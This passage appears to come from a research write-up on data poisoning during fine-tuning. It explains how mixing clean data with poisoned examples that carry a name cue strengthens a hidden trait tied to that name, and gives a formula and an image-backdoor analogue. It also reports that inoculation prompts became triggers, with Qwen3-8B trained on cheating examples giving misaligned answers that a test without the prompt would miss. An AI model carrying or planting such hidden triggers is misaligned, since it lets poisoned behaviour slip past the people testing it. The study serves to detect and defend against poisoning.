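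The longer training doesn't explain the result. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect, and using 20 times as many lists from the German teacher produced at most 4% German answers. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists came from the German teacher. The rate was zero when all the lists came from a single source, whichever source it was.

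Adding up fixed trait scores can't predict this, because the clean lists don't push towards German. Clarke and colleagues explain it with a regression on two features, the number task and the name. The two always occur together in the German teacher's lists, so either could account for the unusual numbers. Because the task is the larger feature, a model that stays close to its starting point links the change mostly to the task. The effect then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, which contains no number task. Clean lists contain the same task without the change, so the model has to link the change to the name, which can also appear in conversation.

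The regression gives the fraction of the trait that appears when a chat prompt contains the name:

L = 1 / ( 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c) )

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists changes linked to the task and to the name, respectively. Training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives L = 0.03 with the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 0.76.

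This is still a linear model and is compatible with the one-step formula for fine-tuning, but the assumption that each example makes a fixed contribution fails. In the one-step formula, an example's contribution depends on the model's current error, and the clean lists change the model's error on the poisoned ones.

Clean data had the opposite effect in Schrodi's experiment because the prompts contained no name or other cue to distinguish the two sources. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from their own data, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. Replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data also eliminated the effect, as the formula predicts for q = 0.

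The pattern also occurs outside subliminal learning. A small image classifier trained on 500 mislabelled digits with a white patch in one corner misclassified 9.8% of other digits with the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch to the training set raised this to 60.5%.

Inoculation prompts can become triggers in the same way. After Qwen3-8B was trained on examples of cheating, all with an inoculation prompt, it gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt. When 80% of the training examples were ordinary answers under a normal system prompt, the rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%. Under the normal prompt, the rate stayed near the original model's, so a test without the inoculation prompt would have missed the change.

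A developer who combines data from several sources therefore needs to test the mixture as well as each part. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a source, such as its templates or tags, before mixing, but they have not tested whether this prevents the effect.
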